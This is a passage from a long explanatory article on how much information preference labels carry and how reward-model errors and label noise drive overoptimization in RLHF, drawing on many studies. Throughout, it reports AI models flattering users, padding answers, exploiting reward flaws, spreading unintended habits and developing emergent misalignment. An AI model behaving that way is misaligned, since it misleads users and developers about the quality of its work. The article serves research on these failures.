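Cao multiplies this chance by the least harm a wrong pick can do to get a lower limit on the model's expected error. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so Cao concludes that, for a given capacity and number of possible targets, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". Cao suggests that this may help explain why models trained on human feedback still flatter users or exploit flaws in their reward. Cao doesn't measure the capacities of real raters, leaving that to future work, so the argument depends on the theorem.

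### Testing the claim

The formula omits the number of labels because the theorem concerns a model that receives one feedback signal about each target. In Cao's definition, the model acts after receiving a single Y and its context. The limit holds no matter how many earlier examples the model has trained on, because those examples concern other targets. Where the paper deals with a whole dataset, each sample has its own target.

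A developer who wants one particular refusal rule is in a different position, because every label can be about that rule. If the errors are independent, m labels can supply up to m × C bits about it, and Fano's inequality becomes:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 rules and 0.37 of a bit per label, this limit reaches zero at 25 labels, but 25 labels may still be too few. The table shows the results of an actual method that uses ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, which are enough to distinguish 1,024 rules. Raters answer each question equally often, with 84% accuracy, and the majority decides. In the first row, they answer only one of the ten questions.

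| Labels about the same rule | Lowest possible chance of error, by Fano's inequality | Chance of error with ten questions and majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 53% | 83% |
| 30 | 0% | 51% |
| 90 | 0% | 7% |
| 150 | 0% | 1% |

More labels from the same raters, through the same channel, reduce the chance of error from near certainty to 1%. Under these conditions, labels alone are enough to cross Cao's bound. Doubling the number of possible rules would add one bit to the target, which by the bit count requires about three more labels. Complicated targets therefore need more labels but can still be learned.

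Treating a whole dataset as a single signal Y would make the theorem apply, but C would then be the capacity of the whole dataset, which grows with the number of labels.

The paper's other main result doesn't support the claim either. It is an upper limit on the model's error, based on PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. When Cao expresses the limit on that gap in terms of capacity, it stops shrinking as the dataset grows. With 0.37 of a bit per label and the most favourable values for the other terms, it settles at about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means only that the proof can't guarantee a lower error, and the error itself may continue to fall.

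### When each model fits

Cao's model fits when the target changes with every label, such as when each user of a chatbot wants something different and gives one piece of feedback. Other users' labels then show only what people usually want, as in the necklace example. *Personalized RewardBench* is close to this case because it has one question per user.

The accumulating model fits when many labels concern one fixed target, such as a company's refusal policy, the accuracy of answers about chemistry or the average taste of a population. The linear reward is an example, because every comparison provides information about the same weights. Most preference datasets mix the two cases. Labels from all raters add information about the part of the target that raters share, and each person's own labels add information about the part specific to that person.

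A version of Cao's claim also holds for a fixed target when the error is in the raters' judgement rather than in how they express it. Suppose all raters have learned the same false fact about a medicine. Their judgement, H, is then the same every time, and the labels can never contain more information about the truth than H does. Cao's theorem doesn't cover such persistent errors, because the paper assumes that the channel's errors are independent across samples.

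## Judging whether a pretrained model needs only a few bits

The 100,000-choice example assumed that the model started with no knowledge of the right answers. Real language models can already write in many styles, refuse requests and solve school mathematics problems before anyone gives them feedback. If a model can already produce the desired behaviour and only has to do so more often, a few bits may be enough. Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, where each attempt also yields about one bit of feedback.

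### Why scarce bits look like a severe limit

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token (a word or part of a word) in different kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, so every token supplies a correct answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text lowers it to about 3.

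Reinforcement learning on a checkable task gives one pass-or-fail result per attempt, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, an attempt may take more than a million tokens. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

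A pass-or-fail reward carries much less than one bit when success is rare. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, revealing that answer supplies log₂(1/p) bits. Marking the model's own attempt right or wrong supplies only H(p) on average, the binary entropy from the previous section:

| How often the model succeeds | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
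| 1 in 100,000 attempts | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, it takes about 5,500 attempts to gain a single bit of information. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

Human comparisons provide similarly little information per token. If two answers have 500 tokens each and the rater is right 84% of the time, the label supplies at most 0.37 bits for 1,000 tokens of text. The reward model can then score millions more answers, but those scores derive from the same labels, so they add no information about what raters want.

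### Why a few bits can go a long way

The usual reply is that some bits are more relevant to a task than others. Most of the information in next-token prediction concerns names, facts and turns of phrase that are irrelevant to any particular task, while every bit of a reward concerns success at the task. The model has already learned language and arithmetic in pretraining, so it doesn't have to learn them from the reward. Ord accepts part of this argument. He notes that the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment has very little value, and that his figures are maximums that a model may not reach in either kind of training.

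*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token. Nothing in a written solution shows which features made it correct, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the useful steps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program scores them. Features that lead to right answers consistently coincide with high rewards, while chance differences in wording cancel out.

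These positions are compatible, because Ord counts how much information is available, while the reply concerns how much a task requires. Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it makes models much better at the tasks they train on, though it does less than pretraining to improve the many skills that nobody targeted.

### An update of 26 bytes

Morris and colleagues tested how small a change to a model can be and still improve its mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to each weight matrix W:

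W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of the original matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems at primary-school level. In each of three passes through the problems, the model wrote four solutions per problem and earned a reward when the final answer matched the key exactly. The researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best one for each update size, averaging over three runs. Accuracy on separate GSM8K problems was as follows:

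| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

An update of 208 bits can't store the answers to thousands of problems. It can take at most 2²⁰⁸ different forms, and a standard result limits how far accuracy on new problems can fall below accuracy on n training problems, with probability at least 1 − δ:

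gap ≤ √((208 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For 7,500 problems and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most about ten percentage points. The same formula gives no useful limit for an update to all 7.6 billion parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive similar guarantees.

The formula assumes that the model had not already been trained on the same problems. Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

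The rise from 76% to 91% may also overstate what the model learned. In the same paper's second experiment, which used a different training and testing set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The 12-point difference between the two starting scores probably reflects how each test prompted the model or read its answers, so part of the first gain could have come from adapting to the test's format.

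Harder problems leave more room for a real improvement. Across six benchmarks in the second experiment, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. But the figures for the untrained and fully trained models came from another team's paper, so differences in testing could affect this comparison too.

The 208 bits are the size of the finished update, not the amount of feedback used to produce it. Training scored four solutions to each of 7,500 problems over three passes, which gives 90,000 rewards, or up to 90,000 bits. The experiment is good evidence that a tiny change was enough to improve the model's mathematics scores, but it doesn't show that a developer could have found that change with 208 bits of feedback.

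### Choosing a known behaviour or specifying a new one

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Choosing among styles a model already has takes very little information. Suppose it can write in 1,000 styles, each equally likely to be the one the developer wants. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits, as with the 1,024 refusal rules in the previous section. At 84% accuracy, this requires at least 28 comparisons, or about 100 well-chosen ones for a fairly reliable choice.

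Now suppose a company wants the model to direct customers' questions about 2,000 products to the right departments. The company assigned the products to 16 departments arbitrarily, so nothing in pretraining makes one assignment more likely than another. Learning each assignment therefore takes 4 bits, and learning all 2,000 takes 8,000 bits and at least 22,000 comparisons. The company would do better to paste the list of assignments into the prompt, which supplies the same 8,000 bits without any comparisons.

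Choosing a style the model can already produce may still take many comparisons if the model rarely uses it. If one answer in 1,000 is in the desired style, only about one random pair in 500 contains an example of it. Prompting the model to write in each candidate style gives raters examples to compare without waiting for them to appear by chance.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four reinforcement-trained Qwen models with their original versions. At each token of an original model's answer, they recorded which token the trained model would have chosen. The two models' choices differed at only about 1–4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. In nearly all of these cases, the trained model's choice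 was among the original model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second.

Akgül and colleagues then swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy inevitably rose to exactly the trained model's level, because these swaps reproduce the trained model's own answer. In a better test, they swapped only where the original model was uncertain. This recovered the whole gain for one pair of models and nearly all of it for another, and it substantially improved the other two pairs, whereas random swaps did not help.

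They also built a simpler training method that adjusts the model only at uncertain points. It used a few hundred of the original model's solutions, each marked right or wrong. Models trained this way matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning when tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Those marks contain at most a few hundred bits, so this result is more direct evidence than the 13-parameter experiment that a little feedback can be enough. That count excludes the marks the researchers used to find suitable problems, which the model solved only some of the time.

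Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, and its length is their total compressed size in bits. Without such a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%.

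Instruction following took far more bits. The best scores on IFEval, a benchmark that automatically checks whether answers obey instructions, took slightly more than 10 million bits, over 500 times the 18,300 bits that 50,000 comparisons can carry. These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program that nobody has found may do as well. They also leave out the work of finding the program, just as the 208 bits leave out the 90,000 rewards.

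Before buying labels, a developer can try to get the desired behaviour from the pretrained model with a prompt. If a 30-token instruction works, the behaviour takes at most about 90 bits to specify, at about 3 bits per token. If neither careful instructions nor a few examples work, the developer should expect to need much more information, though a better prompt might still exist.

### When people supply the labels

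Unlike an exact-match check, human raters don't always give the same verdict on the same answer, and their verdicts can leave the target unclear. Random mistakes alone increase the number of comparisons needed only modestly, raising the minimum from 10 to 28 in the example with 1,000 styles.

Real disagreement requires more feedback because it multiplies the number of targets. If each of 1,000 users independently wants one of the 1,000 styles, the developer needs 10,000 bits instead of 10, and at least 28 comparisons from each user.

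Systematic error is a greater danger, because selecting an undesirable behaviour can take as few bits as selecting a good one. A pretrained model can already pad an answer or flatter a user. If raters lean towards long answers, a few bits are enough to make the model pad. Morris and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that writing longer outputs may take very few parameters, which makes this risk more plausible.

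Experiments on how few comparisons are enough have so far relied heavily on simulated raters or generated data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. Their method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the results that the usual method, which collected all its comparisons on answers from the original model, achieved with 200,000. Twenty thousand choices contain at most 20,000 bits of information, or 2.5 kilobytes.

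A larger reward model, not people, made those choices. Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored each answer, then picked winners at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labels were noisy, but they all came from one fixed set of scores, so the experiment contained no real disagreement between raters. The same reward model also judged the finished models, so learning its quirks counted as an improvement. Asghari and colleagues predict that their method would need only a million labels to match the usual one with a billion, but that figure is an extrapolation.

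*GFRIEND* (2025) instead generates extra training data from a small set of human preferences, and reports performance comparable to that of models trained on larger datasets. The generated examples can only help the model use what it has already learned, including any assumptions the raters would reject. They can't add information about what people want.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that such assumptions can persist through training on preference data. They used reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and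 the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The Gemma-based models again favoured words about relationships, and the Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and independence. The gap narrowed with more data, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

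The gap probably lasted because one-word answers are an unusual test and few comparisons in an ordinary dataset bear on whether love matters more than freedom. On questions that the labels don't cover, the reward model relies on its pretraining, so a developer who collects a few thousand comparisons also adopts the starting model's leanings on everything else.

### When a small signal spreads

A behaviour can also spread from cases that received feedback to cases that didn't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and the reward for that personality favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same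 problem.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. Some answers containing these words were then included in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced their use.

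A model that used creature metaphors only when playing a nerd would have earned the same reward as one that used them everywhere, because both behaved identically in the cases that earned rewards. Only feedback on ordinary answers could have separated them. OpenAI doesn't report whether human comparisons contributed to the reward, but a preference dataset limited to one kind of prompt would have the same limitation.

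Emergent misalignment is a more serious example of unintended spread. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts and subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have found this across model families and sizes, even when the training added only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small change to the weights. They still disagree about why it happens, and estimates of its extent depend on the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

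The starting model seems to influence where the misbehaviour appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Research on emergent misalignment mostly uses example answers rather than comparisons, so it is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

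Held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data won't reveal this sort of spread. A developer also needs to compare the model's answers to unrelated prompts before and after training. OpenAI first investigated its model's verbal habits after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. By the time it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

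## Following reward-model errors into the trained model

The goblin metaphors came from a reward that slightly favoured certain words, which training turned into a habit. Label noise can have the same effect. Suppose a few labelling errors in the training pairs happened to favour answers beginning with "Certainly". Each error affected only one label, but a reward model that has learned to favour the word adds the same bonus every time it appears. Scoring the answer again gives the same result, so the error no longer averages out.

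On a test set, this bonus does little damage, because few answers contain the word and the bonus changes the winner only in close pairs. But policy training searches for answers with high scores, so it favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

### What best-of-16 selects

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

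The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so the highest score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, and the chosen answer is 1.25 standard deviations better than an average answer. With no errors in the scores, it would have been 1.77 standard deviations better.

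The reward model's errors average zero across all 16 answers, but its error on the answer it scores highest averages 1.25. Training passes that error on to the model, while a test set contains errors like those across all 16 answers.

A reward model with errors of this size ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Accuracy against true quality | Rise in score, best-of-16 | Rise in true quality |
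|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 2.18 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The least accurate reward model produces the largest rise in score during training, because its errors give it the widest spread of scores. A large rise in score is therefore poor evidence that the trained model has improved much.

Normally distributed errors waste part of the optimization but don't make it harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proved in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in this case, expected quality rises linearly with the score. The slope is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, or one half in the example. If quality falls while the score rises, the errors can't be normally distributed.

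### Rare, large errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a reward model scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right but overrates the other by a huge and unpredictable amount, perhaps because of odd formatting that never appeared in its training pairs. It overrates good and bad answers equally often.

This reward model ranks about 99% of random pairs correctly, because only two pairs in 100 contain an overrated answer, and in half of those the overrated answer is the better one. But whenever a sample of n answers includes an overrated one, the reward model ranks it first, and its quality is only average. The chance that a sample of 16 contains no overrated answers is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so the average gain is 0.85 × 1.77 = 1.50. With 256 answers, the chance of having no overrated answers falls to 8%.

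| Answers sampled | Quality gain, 75% accurate, normal errors | Quality gain, 99% accurate, rare large errors | Quality gain, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 3.24 |

The 99% accurate model is the better choice at 16 samples but the worse one at 64, and by 1,000 samples all of its benefit is gone. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain only about ten such errors, which could easily look like mislabeled pairs.

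Large errors also appear when the policy produces answers unlike any that raters compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of a training set in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps making its answers longer after that stops helping. They expect this kind of failure, more than noise, to explain why quality eventually fell in their experiments.

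### The scaling laws of 2022

Measuring overoptimization with human raters takes many labels, because researchers must estimate quality at each stage of training. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

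To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability), over answers that the new policy writes

If a policy now writes only half of the answers it used to write, each twice as often as before, the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas:

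best-of-n: gain in quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples.

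Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data. That alone would be weak support, but the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to better policies and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times changed nothing. The researchers found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

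The KL penalty that developers usually add to the reward had an effect like that of stopping training early. The policy stopped changing sooner, but its quality at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

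These experiments contained no label noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. The small reward models made errors only because of their limited size and data. The experiments also could not detect a shared bias in human labels, since the gold model was correct by definition.

### How label noise contributes

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested the effect of noise directly. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and collected comparisons from crowdworkers on 10,000 prompts. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the trained model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003. With human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell as they optimized harder. In best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, it peaked at an n of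 about 16. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, it peaked after 40–80 of 390 steps.

The researchers then tried to reproduce this pattern with simulated raters. Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they produced no overoptimization, and the win rate kept rising. The decline appeared when the researchers used 13 simulated raters and flipped 25% of the labels at random.

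Dubois and colleagues tested the two changes separately with best-of-n to find out which was responsible. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with more samples, whether the labels came from one simulated rater or 13. With flips, the win rate seemed to decline even with a single simulated rater, though the decline was strongest with both changes. They conclude that label noise produced most of the effect. They also compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and found that 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization.

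That threshold is probably specific to a dataset of this size. By the (1 − 2e)² rule for weak clues, where e is the share of flipped labels, 10,000 comparisons are worth about 4,200 error-free ones at a flip rate of 17.5%, 2,500 at 25% and 900 at 35%. The decline therefore appeared roughly where the number of equivalent error-free comparisons approached the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found necessary. The models were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a developer with ten times as many labels could tolerate more noise.

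Noise also affected how well the models did in human evaluations. The win rate was 44% before PPO, 50% after training on the single GPT-4 rater's labels, and 43% after training on the noisy simulated labels. Training on human labels raised it most, to 55%, even though the crowdworkers disagreed with one another much more than GPT-4 disagreed with itself. Low noise therefore helped, but not enough to make up for the difference between GPT-4's preferences and people's.

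### Replications and corrections since 2022

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes it as "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimization, when GPT-4's judgements stand in for true quality. But a formula with the same form as the one for best-of-n fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact curve.

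The effect of the policy's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with a later result for direct alignment methods, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and the later result comes from a different kind of training.

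The most important addition concerns the number of comparisons, for which the 2022 work had no formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt. The limit has two parts because either the policy's movement or the data can run out first:

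- A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). For best-of-16, this gives 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model achieves 1.77.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those, and the best of m normal draws rises only with √(ln m).

The limit set by the data therefore rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If every compared answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

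To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They recorded the highest quality each reached under best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, while curves based on M or √M fitted much worse.

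The pattern persisted when they drew labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. This is consistent with *AlpacaFarm*, because Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses the labels of close pairs, where a wrong label matters little, while *AlpacaFarm* flipped labels on clear and close pairs equally often. The noise could also have lowered the fitted curve without changing its shape, so the good fit doesn't show that the noise was harmless.

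The experiment by Aouad and colleagues can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, a distinction that matters to anyone buying labels. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The theory also treats each answer's quality as independent of every other answer's, although reward models work by learning what answers have in common.

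Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to ln(pM). This is a useful rule for growth, but developers can't use it to calculate a specific value because nobody knows p for a real dataset. For 10,000 comparisons, ln M is 9.2, yet the policies in *AlpacaFarm* did best at about 16 samples, where the KL divergence is 1.84.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

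A more accurate reward model usually produces a better policy, but accuracy is an unreliable guide to the policy's quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each substitute, they measured how often it agreed with the gold model on test pairs. They also optimized a policy against the substitute and measured how much of the possible gain in gold score the policy achieved.

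The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Choosing the most accurate reward model for PPO gave a policy that performed, on average, about as well as the second-best of nine.

Real reward models may be harder to judge than these ten, which differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. Two reward models with the same accuracy can also differ in their biases or in how often they make very large errors.

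How informative accuracy was also depended on the test pairs. Pairs with a middling answer and a poor one were most informative for best-of-n, while pairs with an excellent answer and a middling one were most informative for PPO, which pushes the policy further. A test set made up mostly of obviously bad answers would therefore miss the errors that matter most late in training.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. In each case, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

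This is weak evidence of a general rule. The reward models that scored the finished policies were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best of those used in training. Chen and colleagues also searched over many combinations of accuracy and training time. Since most reward models fall between the least and most accurate, the top result would often come from a moderately accurate one by chance.

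### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation of why accuracy can mislead. They studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, and their argument runs as follows:

1. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. The size of each change depends on how far apart the scores are.
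2. Reward variance measures this spread across the answers that the policy is likely to write. If the scores are nearly equal, the variance is low and each training step changes little.
3. The steps also can't speed up quickly, because low variance limits how fast the gradient can grow. The time needed to raise quality by a given amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3).
4. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write.
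5. It follows that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach more slowly than a much less accurate one.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly, but the gap is only 0.02. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the first training step is 40 times as strong. The reward variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.16, which lowers the minimum training time by a factor of about 12.

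In this example, the developer could simply multiply the scores by 40, but rescaling doesn't help when a reward model scores sensible prose far above nonsense and gives two sensible answers nearly the same score. A policy that already writes sensible prose then learns little, even though the scores cover a wide range overall.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and again used a reward model as the source of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also built one that ranked every answer correctly but compressed the gaps. On a common scale, the main examples compare as follows:

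| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

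The reward model with compressed gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on true quality was slower than training on one of the imperfect reward models. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model that the researchers had deliberately designed to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

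With longer training, the imperfect reward models lost their advantage, as true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Accuracy and variance together predicted the gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy determines whether a higher score means a better answer, and variance determines how quickly the policy reaches higher scores.

Label noise can reduce both. A 25% label-flip rate shrinks a score gap of 1 to 0.47. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, reward variance would fall to about 22% of its original value, but the ranking would not change. Rescaling the scores would undo this uniform shrinkage, but not the extra random errors from the noise.

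Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but similar scores to another's. Razin and colleagues confirmed with public reward models that the best reward model differed between starting policies.

This may help explain a result from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models that scored highly on the benchmark did well in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so compressed gaps do no harm, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps and on how well the reward model handles answers that appear only as the policy changes. A developer who plans to use PPO should therefore test candidate reward models in short PPO runs with the actual policy rather than choose one from a leaderboard. *Scaling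 Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the difference between accuracy and policy performance as already established.

### Deciding how hard to optimize

No formula can yet tell a developer in advance where quality will peak, so the developer has to measure it with new human judgements:

1. Set aside a random sample of prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trains on.
2. Save the policy at several stages of training, or choose several values of n, and record the KL divergence at each.
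3. At each stage, have raters compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, in random order and without knowing which is which.
4. Use the reward model's scores for the same pairs to calculate the win rate that it predicts, with the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Stop where the predicted win rate keeps rising but the human one doesn't.

With 400 comparisons at each stage, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

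| KL divergence | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
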